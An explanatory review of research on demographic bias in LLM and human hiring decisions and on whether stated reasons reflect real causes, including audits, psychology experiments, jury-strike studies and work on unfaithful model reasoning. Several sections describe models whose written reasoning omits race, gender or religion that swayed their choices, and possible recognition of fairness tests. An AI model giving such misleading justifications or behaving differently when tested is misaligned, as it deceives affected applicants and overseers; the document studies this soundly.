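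The direction of gender bias can depend on the occupation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026, *PNAS*) built over 14,000 CVs typical of the Mexican labour market and switched only the name and stated gender. Female truck drivers scored higher when presented as men, and male nurses and primary school teachers scored higher when presented as women. In the experiment with 98 occupations, the average gap in screening scores was near zero, because women lost in some male-dominated occupations and gained in some female-dominated ones. An audit of only a few occupations could therefore find bias in either direction, depending on which occupations it included. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the biases accumulate from the writing of a CV to the screening.

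This does not hold everywhere. In the Japanese study, women had about the same advantage for doctor and finance manager jobs as for nurse and secretary jobs. Background detail may also matter. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates when they added realistic hiring context.

Finally, bias differs between models, even within a family. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 showed no reliable gap. Results for the same model can also differ between studies. GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' audit, but in a 2024 benchmark called JobFair, which Hoffstedde and colleagues summarise, it was biased against men in every industry tested. A finding about GPT-3.5 is therefore specific to the résumés, instructions and answer format used.

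Some disagreements may come from design mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran found one in their own work. When they reworded their instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names on a five-point scale. In the reworded test, however, they had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications. When they compared similar applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

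### Null results in newer models

In that audit, published in September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no effect of race or gender. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 on job applications, credit files and emergency medical cases that differed only in the name. The models rated cases from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked four cases at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of tests.

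For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the null result is strong. The shares of Black and White applicants shortlisted differed by 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. The test could detect a gap of about half a percentage point, so a gap like the 2.1-point one at large American employers would almost certainly have shown up. The ratings are less clear-cut. They favored applicants with Black names by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, close to the smallest difference the test could distinguish from zero. In two models, this difference nearly disappeared when the researchers let them reason before answering. The rankings in lending and medicine were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

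Models might pass such tests because they recognise them. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four identical applications under names from four racial groups, the models ranked all four equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89 per cent of answers. But they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may just reflect identical qualifications. The researchers' ranking results come from sets in which the qualifications also varied, and the models described only 2 per cent of these as fairness tests. They never described an application shown on its own that way. Recognition therefore probably does not explain the null result on shortlisting, unless the models recognised the test without mentioning it.

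Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, about as much as the largest demographic effect on the rankings. The estimated demographic effect was smaller, but the two estimates are too imprecise to say for certain which effect is larger.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested surnames associated with India's legally protected castes and tribes against other surnames, on résumés for 14 kinds of job. It also found no reliable difference between the two groups in how four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, scored or shortlisted the résumés. Some individual scores did differ widely. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, from the protected group, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Other pairs differed by as much in the opposite direction. Roy and colleagues picked these examples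 after seeing the results, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such differences occur.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how often a name changes a model's answer. GPT-5.4-mini had no reliable racial gap. It accepted only the White applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black applicant in 904, so its answer changed with the name in about 7 per cent of all pairs. Some of these changes may be noise, because even at its most predictable setting a model can answer the same request differently. In the rest, the name decided the outcome for an individual applicant, but these decisions did not add up to a bias against a group. Arcuschin and colleagues' test for unstated factors would miss them because it detects only an imbalance between the two directions of change.

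All these null results concern names, and a model that treats Emily and Lakisha alike may still respond to other signs of race. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models suggested less prestigious jobs to people whose text was in African American English.

### Direction and size compared with employers

The audit by Gao and colleagues allows the closest comparison with employers, because it copies the design of Kline and colleagues. In the table, a positive figure means an advantage for White or male applicants. An asterisk marks figures that chance could explain.

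| Decision-maker | Positive replies | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 large American employers | about 24% | +2.1 | about 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
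| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5 showed a racial gap like the employers'. All 13 later models either favoured Black names or showed no reliable gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 is the only model in the older generation, and its gap might not have been typical of its time.

GPT-3.5 also matches the employers less closely than it seems. It accepted 91 per cent of applicants, so by the ratio Quillian and colleagues prefer, White applicants did only about 2 per cent better, compared with 9 per cent at the large employers. The same gap looks much bigger when measured by rejections, because GPT-3.5 rejected Black applicants about a quarter more often than White ones. An employer who can interview only a few people has to reject most applicants, whereas a model that judges one application at a time can accept nearly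 everyone.

The large employers had almost no average gender gap, whereas the models tend to favour women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in the table, accepting about 28 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men. This ratio of about 1.26 falls between the racial ratios of 1.09 at the large employers and 1.5 in Boston and Chicago.

The gaps also vary among models and among companies. Across the 14 models Gao and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of the gaps works out to about 1.1 points for race and 1.8 for gender. Across companies, Kline and colleagues estimated 1.9 and 2.7 points, respectively. Knowing which model an employer uses is therefore about as important as knowing which company is hiring, though the 14 models are not a random sample.

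Wang and colleagues also compared the effects with those of education, and found that being female or Black helped a candidate about as much as six months to a year of extra education. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, a White name was worth roughly eight more years of experience. A year of education is not the same as a year of experience, but the models' preference is probably weaker. The employer experiments have no counterpart to the salary gap that Keita and colleagues found, because they ended at the callback, before anyone had discussed pay.

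## The reasons people give for biased choices

In laboratory experiments, psychologists give volunteers files on invented candidates, switch the candidates' gender or race between groups of volunteers, and record the volunteers' choices and reasons. Each volunteer sees only one version, so these experiments can show that choices shifted with gender or race and that few volunteers mentioned either, but not which volunteers would have chosen differently if they had seen the other version.

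### Whichever qualification the man has

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) asked volunteers to choose between two finalists for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. For some volunteers the man had more education and the woman more experience, and for others it was the reverse. The volunteers then explained their choice. They were all considering the same job, so different job requirements could not account for any difference in their reasons.

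They tended to choose the man in both versions, and whichever qualification he held became the one that mattered.

Suppose 70 per cent of volunteers choose the man over the woman when he has more education and she has more experience, and 70 per cent still choose him when the qualifications are swapped. If everyone had a fixed ranking of the two qualifications, each person would choose the man in exactly one version, and the two figures would add up to 100. They add up to 140, so in every 100 volunteers, those who would choose the man either way outnumber those who would choose the woman either way by 40. Volunteers who chose by qualification may have given accurate reasons. A volunteer who cites education could be one of them or could have chosen the man regardless, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

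This works only if the two finalists are about equally strong. If one were plainly better, most volunteers would choose that finalist regardless of gender, and there would be little bias to explain.

Norton and colleagues call the pattern casuistry, an old word for clever but unsound reasoning. They found it in six studies covering hiring and college admissions, gender and race, and preferences for the volunteers' own group and for another group. They argue that shifting the criteria lets people look unbiased to themselves as well as to others, which would mean that many of the volunteers were not lying.

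### Choosing a police chief

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen measured the shift in criteria more directly in 2005. Each volunteer assessed one candidate for police chief, either a man or a woman. The file described the candidate as either well educated but not streetwise, or streetwise but not well educated. The volunteers also rated how important various qualities were for the job.

In the first experiment, volunteers rated the importance of education at 8.27 on average when the male candidate had it and 7.07 when he did not. The job was the same in both cases, so the candidate's strengths should have made no difference to what it required. There was no such increase when the educated candidate was a woman. This counts against the explanation that reading about an educated person brings education to mind and makes it seem more important, because that effect would have raised the rating just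 as much for her.

A stereotype could have helped the man in two ways. The volunteers might have seen him as tougher or better at communicating than a woman with the same file, or they might have seen the two alike and changed their minds about what a police chief needs. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues summarised the original results as favouring the second account, with gender affecting which criteria the volunteers endorsed but not how they perceived the candidate. Like the invented manager's remark about schooling, an explanation produced this way can be true of the candidate and wrong only in the weight it gives to his strengths.

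*A Suppression-Justification Approach to Prejudice in Resume Screening* (Sachs, Homan and Lancee, 2026) describes a 2001 study by Frazer and Wiersma with nearly the opposite result. Participants treated minority and majority candidates alike when selecting them, but wrongly reported that the minority candidates seemed less intelligent.

Moscatelli et al. (2020), in *Men Should Be Competent, Women Should Have It All*, found that evaluators applied more criteria to women than to men, so women might have to meet more requirements to get the same job. This can also produce unequal treatment in which the stated reasons are true. If an employer asks only whether a man is competent, but asks whether a woman is competent, honest and pleasant, she may lose the job over a real shortcoming that nobody looked for in the man.

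### Fixing the criteria in advance

Uhlmann and Cohen also tested whether the shifting criteria helped to produce the bias or only covered it up. They had some volunteers commit to the hiring criteria before learning the candidate's gender, and the bias disappeared in this group.

This is hard to explain if the criteria were just an excuse added to a finished decision. Volunteers determined to choose a man could have stuck to their criteria and rated him higher anyway, or looked for another excuse. They did not, which suggests that many people favour a man only while they can find a standard by which he deserves to be chosen. Alternatively, the request to commit may have made volunteers more careful, or warned them that the researchers would check for consistency. Moscatelli et al. recommend the same remedy, setting specific criteria before evaluators learn a candidate's gender.

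In the 2005 experiments, the volunteers who felt most objective discriminated most. Feeling objective may lead people to trust whatever comes to mind, including a stereotype. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who always finds a respectable reason for choosing the man has little cause to suspect a bias and so may come to feel objective.

Uhlmann and Cohen tried to separate these possibilities in 2007 by making some people feel objective before they judged the candidates. According to Tierney and colleagues, those people relied more on their sexist beliefs and on stereotypes that the experiment had just brought to mind. This supports the first possibility but doesn't rule out the second.

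### Room for a justification

Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner studied university admissions in 2002. They asked students who had scored higher or lower on a measure of prejudice to assess Black and White applicants. Some applicants had consistently strong records, some had consistently weak ones, and others had good school grades but poor entrance-test scores, or the reverse.

The more prejudiced students discriminated against Black applicants when the applicants' records were mixed, but not when they were uniformly strong or weak. They also weighed the conflicting grades and scores differently for Black and White applicants, in ways that could justify the discrimination. With a mixed record, an assessor can justify either accepting or rejecting the applicant by choosing which part to emphasize, whereas top marks in everything give no acceptable reason for rejection.

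This result fits a theory of prejudice that Crandall and Eshleman published in 2003 and that Sachs and colleagues adopt. In that theory, people usually restrain their prejudice, and it affects what they do only if the restraint fails or they find a justification. The justification can come from the candidate's file, as in the admissions experiment, or from the employer. Sachs and colleagues cite two earlier studies that linked more discriminatory hiring to organisations that openly preferred similar staff, for example by stressing that a new employee must "fit in".

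When an experiment with clearly strong or clearly weak candidates finds no bias, the volunteers may still have had a preference but no respectable way to act on it. For the same reason, a strict rule about qualifications may reduce discrimination without changing anyone's attitudes.

### A preference for Black applicants

People also hide preferences that would help a disadvantaged group. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), volunteers making hypothetical college admissions decisions favoured Black candidates over White ones but justified their decisions on nonracial grounds. The volunteers' levels of prejudice predicted both which candidate they chose and how they justified the choice.

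Hostility can't explain why these volunteers left race out. Many might have been able to defend a preference for Black applicants openly, for example by appealing to diversity or past injustice. They may have thought race an improper reason in either direction, or believed they were judging by grades. In either case, someone who read only the justifications couldn't tell from the omission which group benefited, and might have concluded that race played no part.

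The second study tested when the justifications arise. Norton and colleagues concluded that people form them as a natural part of evaluating the candidates, and not only strategically or afterwards. Justifications formed during evaluation fall outside Cushman's narrow definition of rationalization, which requires the act to come first.

An employer may not get more honest reasons by having staff write them down while they read the applications, before they decide. If staff have already started to favour one candidate, their notes will contain the same distorted criteria as an explanation written a week later. In the police-chief experiment, by contrast, the volunteers committed to their criteria before they knew the candidate's gender, so a preference for one gender could not yet influence the criteria.

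### Jury selection and the Batson rule

American courts require lawyers to explain suspicious decisions to remove prospective jurors. Before a trial, the lawyers on each side may normally remove a limited number without giving a reason, a power known as the peremptory strike. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not use it to remove jurors because of their race. Later law extended the ban to sex and some other characteristics.

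Offit (2022) describes the procedure for contesting a strike. The objecting side must first present enough evidence to make discrimination plausible. If the judge agrees that it has, the lawyer who made the strike can offer a "neutral" explanation. The objecting side must then persuade the judge that the strike was discriminatory despite this explanation. The procedure works only if the judge can tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

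Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested this with college students, advanced law students and practising attorneys. As Morrison describes the scenario in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, participants played a prosecutor in a robbery and aggravated assault case that relied heavily on DNA evidence. They had one strike left to use on one of two prospective jurors. One juror was familiar with police misconduct and the other was sceptical about statistics, so a prosecutor had grounds to be wary of both. In one version the first juror was Black and the second White, and in the other their races were reversed.

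| Prospective juror | Struck when Black | Struck when White |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar with police misconduct | 77% | 53% |
| Sceptical about statistics | 47% | 23% |

Both rows show the same result, that changing the jurors' races shifted 24 per cent of the strikes from one juror to the other. Everyone struck one of the two jurors, so when 77 per cent struck the first, the remaining 23 per cent struck the second. The profiles mattered too, since the juror familiar with police misconduct was struck more often in both versions.

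The participants rarely cited race, and 96 per cent gave either the first juror's familiarity with police misconduct or the second juror's doubts about statistics as their most important reason. The arithmetic from the hiring example gives a rough estimate of how many of these answers were wrong. The shares that struck the Black juror in the two versions, 77 and 47 per cent, add up to 124, so at least 24 in every 100 participants would have struck the Black juror either way. Only 4 in 100 put any other reason first. Even if all 4 were among those 24, about 20 in 100 struck someone because of race and gave a neutral characteristic as their main reason. These sample estimates suggest that race was an unstated factor for a substantial minority. For up to three quarters of the participants, the stated reason may well have been the real one.

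Sommers and Norton conclude that people are reluctant to admit the influence of race even when they know nothing about the Batson rule. The rule gives lawyers a further motive, because a lawyer who admits that race played a part loses the strike. Morrison notes that the neutral reason need not be "persuasive, or even plausible" to satisfy Batson's second step. One trial lawyer whom Morrison quotes said that "pretext is the name of the game here" and admitted the temptation to lie in court.

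Some lawyers knowingly strike jurors because of their race. Morrison cites a study by David Baldus of 317 capital murder trials in Philadelphia, in which prosecutors struck mostly Black jurors and defence counsel struck mostly White ones. Baldus concluded that both sides saw discrimination as a rational and even ethical way to protect their clients. Other lawyers may deceive themselves. In *Batson*, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that a prosecutor's unconscious racism might make a Black juror seem "sullen" or "distant" when a White juror who behaved the same way would not. A judge with the same bias might then be convinced when the prosecutor gives this as the reason for the strike.

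Challenges to jury strikes sometimes succeed. A document from New Jersey Courts describes *Minetos*, in which the plaintiff accused the defendants of striking Black and Hispanic jurors because of their race and ethnicity. One of the defendants' reasons was that a juror, Eddie Rosa, did not think people necessarily needed to speak English on the job. The plaintiff won the challenge even though this view had some bearing on the plaintiff's claim. But a judge can't rerun jury selection with the jurors' races swapped to see whether the lawyer would have struck the same people.

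### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

Much of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers, and the experiments by Uhlmann and Cohen used small samples. Small studies that detect an effect often overestimate its size, and journals make this worse if they mainly publish positive results. Tierney and colleagues cite research showing that published management articles are far more likely to report statistically significant effects than unpublished dissertations on the same questions.

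In 2020 Tierney and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reported a much larger test. They combined key materials from the first police-chief experiment of 2005 and an experiment on objectivity from the 2007 paper, and publicly registered their predictions in advance. None of the original effects replicated, and several were reversed.

| | Original experiments, 2005 and 2007 | Replication, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
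| Choices by male evaluators | Favoured the male candidate | Favoured the female candidate |
| Importance of hiring criteria | Shifted to suit the male candidate | No overall shift |
| Evaluators who felt most objective | Shifted criteria in men's favour | Shifted criteria in women's favour |
| Making male evaluators feel objective | Increased bias against women | Raised their ratings of women |

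Female evaluators had no consistent preference. They showed some signs of the old pattern of discrimination against women, but these depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

The reversal among men was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, but it contradicted most forecasts. Before the results came out, 194 other scientists had predicted how male evaluators would behave, and 184 of them expected discrimination against women.

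The simplest explanation is that the original results were flukes. Another is that the volunteers had changed. The original experiments were over 15 years old, and the #MeToo movement had since drawn attention to the mistreatment of women. Participants who had taken part in similar studies, or who strongly rejected sexist beliefs, tended to favour the female candidate. Tierney and colleagues think that men in particular may have overcorrected for fear of looking sexist, since men are more likely than women to express that fear but less likely to support feminism. There is a similar worry that language models behave well because they recognise a fairness test.

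One result fits the idea that something was holding the men back. Some participants did a task that threatened their self-image, and others did one that affirmed it. After the threat, men no longer favoured the woman, but they did not favour the man either. Tierney and colleagues call their explanation highly speculative. Even if it is right, it would not support the original finding that people adjust hiring criteria to suit a man, because the replication found no such adjustment overall.

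The participants who felt most objective shifted their criteria towards women's strengths. This suggests that evaluators may shift criteria in whichever direction they lean, as volunteers did when they favoured Black applicants in the 2006 study. But the shift appeared only in part of the sample, and the theory behind the original experiments had predicted the opposite, so it needs a separate test.

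Results of gender experiments have reversed elsewhere too. *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, published by Unsafe Science, describes three studies that repeated a well-known experiment. The original had found science faculty biased against women, but the new studies found bias against men. The article also argues that most experiments on academic hiring, including the better ones, show bias against men, though it is itself part of that debate. The direction of gender bias in laboratory hiring tasks now seems unreliable, whatever one concludes about the reasons people give for it.

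Evidence for the theory that prejudice needs a justification has also been inconsistent. Sachs and colleagues asked 482 Dutch participants, many of whom handled personnel matters in their jobs, to judge the résumé of a Dutch or a Dutch-Moroccan applicant, some of them under time pressure. More prejudiced participants reported being less likely to invite the Dutch-Moroccan applicant, but only under high time pressure or if their own employer had a relatively unfriendly attitude to diversity. A second study with 255 participants did not replicate these results.

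The second sample was about half the size of the first, and researchers need many participants to detect an effect that appears only under certain conditions. The failed replication is therefore not strong evidence against the theory, but it leaves little reason to rely on the first result. Both studies mainly measured the likelihood of an invitation, so even a successful replication would not have shown how participants explained rejecting someone.

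The six 2004 studies support one another to some extent because they found the same pattern with different groups and decisions, but they all come from one team. Tierney and colleagues cite evidence that finding an effect in several variations of a study does not make it more likely to survive an exact repetition. One advantage of the jury experiment is that it included practising attorneys, whose work requires them to make and defend such choices.

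### Beliefs, wishes and commitment

Tierney and colleagues reanalysed a large study by Charles Ebersole that tested whether committing to criteria in advance reduces bias in a judgement unrelated to hiring. They did not repeat the experiment in which volunteers committed to hiring criteria. In Ebersole's study, parents and people who expected to have children read about studies that compared home care with day care and reached different conclusions by different methods. One method assigned children to a type of care at random, and the other used statistics to match children already in home care with children already in day care.

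Participants tended to think better of whichever method had supported what they already believed. This is criteria shifting applied to evidence instead of job candidates. Ebersole asked some participants to say which method was more valid before they saw any results. The effect disappeared among these participants, as the hiring bias had in the 2005 study.

The same data cast doubt on the idea that people shift criteria to get the answer they want. The crucial participants thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, so they presumably hoped they were wrong. In an earlier, smaller study from 2011, Uhlmann and two colleagues had found that such people praised whichever method showed day care to be harmless. In Ebersole's study, they instead favored the method that supported their belief that home care was better.

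People who rate a method poorly because its result contradicts their beliefs may be reasoning badly, but they may also be reasoning sensibly, since surprising results are more often wrong. Similarly, an evaluator who expects men to make better police chiefs might see a strong female candidate and conclude that her particular strengths can't be what the job requires. The evaluator could do this without wanting to keep women out or having anything to hide, and the explanation would still leave out gender. Committing to criteria beforehand should counter this kind of bias as well as a wish to hire a man.

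## The reasons language models give for biased choices

Unlike the volunteers in the hiring experiments, a language model can judge both versions of a case and explain each decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and three co-authors used this to test whether the chains of thought of two early assistants, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, mentioned what influenced their answers. In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including some they would otherwise have answered correctly, and their explanations justified A without mentioning the pattern.

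Turpin and co-authors' social-bias questions were closer to the experiments on people. Each question described two people, such as a Black man and a White man, and asked which had done something discreditable. One version included weak evidence against one person, and a second version moved that evidence to the other. A model that followed the evidence would change its answer. When a model accused the same person both times, it somewhat more often chose the one the stereotype suggested, and in its reasoning it could rely on the evidence in one version and play it down in the other. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), an audit of hiring with anonymised résumés, cites this work as grounds for running each test both with and without a request for reasons.

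### Realistic details and neutral reasons

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) looked for the same omission in the reasons models give for hiring decisions. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology, with names and pronouns that signalled the applicant's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination, one of which equally forbade favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. When the prompts gave little information about the employer, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

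Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from the careers page of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The largest gaps, averaged over the four warnings, were about 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black and female applicants.

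Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase on Meta's page praising variety of background, which might have prompted the preference. Asking the three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the measurable racial gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The prompts still didn't fully match real hiring, since most lacked a detailed job description.

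In another test, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White and in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. Deleting names would not prevent this bias, because employers usually want to know where an applicant studied.

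Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in the conditions where decisions had shifted, both by searching for keywords and by having GPT-4o read it. They found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, using its longer, trained reasoning, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision flipped for 63 résumés, and the reasoning mentioned neither race nor gender for any of them.

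One of these résumés described an engineer with about twenty years of military and government IT work. Claude 4 Sonnet evaluated it once under the name Tamika Williams and once under the name Todd Baker. Both times, it criticized the military background and the unpolished format. But it called Williams "interview-worthy despite some format issues" and rejected Baker, citing an "outdated resume format" and his lack of work at modern technology companies.

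Two features of the design make it less surprising that the models' explanations didn't mention race or gender. The three commercial models had room for only a sentence or two, and every model had just been given a warning that race and gender must not affect the decision. If a model had written "I prefer her because she is Black", its answer would have shown that it had broken its instructions, much as a lawyer who admits to striking a juror because of race loses the strike. Some of the 63 flips may also have come from chance variation in the model's answers, in which case race and gender had no influence to report.

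### Editing race and gender inside the model

Swapping a name shows that the name affected the decision but not how, so Karvonen and Marks altered four open models while they were running. At each layer, a language model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for each group across a separate set of artificial decision problems about Black and White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction running roughly from "White" to "Black". They rescaled it so that dimensions with large natural variation wouldn't dominate, and set its length to one. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

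Call the direction *u* and an activation *v*. The position of *v* along *u* is a single number, written ⟨v, u⟩. If *b* is the midpoint between the average positions of the two groups, the edit replaces *v* with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Suppose the two averages lie at −1 and 3, so *b* is 1. An activation at 2.5 moves back by 1.5 and one at −0.5 moves forward by 1.5, so both end up at 1. The rest of the activation doesn't change, so the model should still be able to use the applicant's degree and work history. Karvonen and Marks made this edit at every layer and for every word.

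The gaps fell below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all. A written instruction had not done this, and one had also failed when Hoffstedde and colleagues tried it in Japanese. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by half a point or less in two models, 1.1 points in a third and 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B.

This is evidence of cause because the edit changes one part of the computation and the biased decisions change with it. The college test strengthens this evidence. The directions for race came from artificial problems that signalled race in other ways, such as by name, yet moving activations along them shrank the gap between Howard and Georgetown to a low level. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges may differ in prestige or academic focus as well as in the race they signal, so the gap alone would not prove that the models had inferred race. But if prestige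 had produced the gap, most of it should have remained after the edit.

The edit may have removed more than race and gender, though. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of applicants that Gemma 3 12B accepted from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but this one looks too large for that. If a 10-point racial gap closes because the model accepts more of the less favoured half of applicants, the overall rate rises by only 5 points. The direction that the edit removed probably also made the model stricter in general.

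Another gap in the argument is that Karvonen and Marks edited activations in Mistral and Gemma models but searched the reasoning of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. They used different models because editing activations requires access to a model's internals. They did find hints that features related to race and gender were active in later layers while a model wrote neutral reasons, but they call that analysis exploratory because they had few models and many ways of choosing what to look at.

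### An automated search for unstated factors

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender, while Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of factors. Their cases were 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. For each task, a language model read 30 cases and proposed factors that might sway a biased judge. A second model wrote two versions of every case, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite, and a third discarded factors whose versions differed in other important ways. The model under test then judged both versions, and the researchers kept the factors that shifted its decisions but that it seldom cited.

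Tests of seven models from 2025 revealed 52 unstated biases, some of which are the same bias under a different wording or cue. The average shift was 3.4 percentage points and the largest was 6. Every gender bias favoured women and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minority applicants. The tests also turned up factors that nobody had asked about. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in formal or correct English, and QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish.

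The table shows pairs in which the same fact was interpreted in opposite ways. The last column gives the share of flipped decisions in which the reasons cited the factor.

| Model and task | What changed | Same fact, two readings | Shift | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loan | Majority or minority religion | Debt-to-income ratio: an insurmountable concern, or outweighed by creditworthiness | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
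| Claude Sonnet 4, loan | White or African American | A janitor's income of $156,564: possible fraud, or a strength | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Male or female name and pronouns | An SAT score of 1130: a serious hurdle, or a poor guide to potential | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loan | Faulty or flawless English | A credit score of 584: too low to approve, or acceptable given low debts | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

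In the religion example, the two applications differed by one sentence and had identical financial details. Claude Sonnet 4 did not mention religion in either response.

Most factors that affected the models' decisions appeared in their stated reasons. Changing an applicant's address from a distant country to the job's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and this factor always appeared in the reasons. For QwQ-32B, 96 of the 99 factors that significantly affected loan decisions appeared in the reasoning often enough for the method to discard them. The factors that go unstated tend to have small effects.

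Models also differ in how often they mention race. For one racial factor in university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses and GPT-4.1 in 6 per cent. Grok guessed from the name Shanice that an applicant probably belonged to an underrepresented minority and wrote that this "adds diversity value", although the prompt had not mentioned diversity. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

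James Chua and Owain Evans found in 2025 that reasoning models admitted the influence of a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, in 59 per cent of cases, against 7 per cent for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues saw no such advantage for biases that nobody had planted. They compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but lacks the reasoning training, and each had three unstated biases on the loan task. A model can easily refer to a professor's opinion because the prompt states it, but a name may affect a decision without any sentence in the reasoning depending on it.

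### Counting flipped decisions

Whether a shift of 3.7 points could be due to chance depends on how many decisions flipped. In an invented example that roughly matches the religion result, the model reviews 2,500 pairs of loan applications. It approves only the minority-religion version in 220 pairs and only the majority-religion version in 128. In the other 2,152 pairs, it approves both or rejects both. The difference in approval rates is (220 − 128)/2,500, or about 3.7 percentage points.

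McNemar's test treats the 348 flipped pairs like coin tosses. If religion made no difference, the expected number in each direction would be 174, with a standard deviation of √348/2, or about 9.3. The observed 220 is 46 above expectation, almost five standard deviations. The usual statistic is the square of that distance, which simplifies to

(220 − 128)² / (220 + 128) = 8,464 / 348 ≈ 24.3.

A value this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. The published p-value for religion is about the same.

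The same 3.7-point difference would be much weaker evidence if the model's decisions had flipped more often in both directions. With 1,000 flips one way and 908 the other, the difference would still be 92, but the statistic would be only 4.4 and the p-value about 0.035. Arcuschin and colleagues would not have counted this result as significant, because they tested dozens of factors on each model and required p-values of roughly 0.0003 to 0.0016 to keep false alarms rare.

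They also report 95 per cent confidence intervals, and for a third of the detected biases these include zero, which seems to contradict the tests. This is probably because the formula ignores the pairing and treats the two sets of decisions as if they came from separate groups of applicants. For religion, it gives an interval from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while an interval that accounts for the pairing, calculated from the invented counts, runs from 2.2 to 5.1.

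### Chance flips and missing mentions

McNemar's test works well despite random variation, because random flips fall about equally in both directions. Random variation is more of a problem for measuring stated reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues let the models' answers vary somewhat from run to run and collected one response to each version, so some decisions would have flipped without any change to the application. Religion didn't cause those flips, so a model that doesn't mention it isn't omitting a reason for them.

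In the invented example, suppose the 128 flips in favour of the majority religion are random and the same number of random flips went the other way. Religion then accounts for 92 of the 348 flips. A perfectly open model would cite religion in those 92 cases and no others, giving a mention rate of 26 per cent. That is under the 30 per cent cut-off, so the method would label religion an unstated factor.

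The actual mention rates were too low for this to explain. A rate of 12.4 per cent implies that the reasons cited religion in about 43 of the 348 flipped pairs. Even if religion decided all 43, it would have gone unmentioned in at least 49 of the 92 pairs it decided. The result for ethnicity is clearer still. Its gap and p-value imply about 150 flipped pairs, 120 in one direction and 30 in the other, so ethnicity probably decided around 90, but Claude Sonnet 4 cited it in only two or three.

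A single pair is much weaker evidence. By the same reasoning, only about four in ten of the 220 flips in favour of minority-religion applicants would be due to religion. The two readings of the debt ratio show what an unstated bias would look like, but we can't tell whether religion caused that particular flip. Running each version several times would show whether it did.

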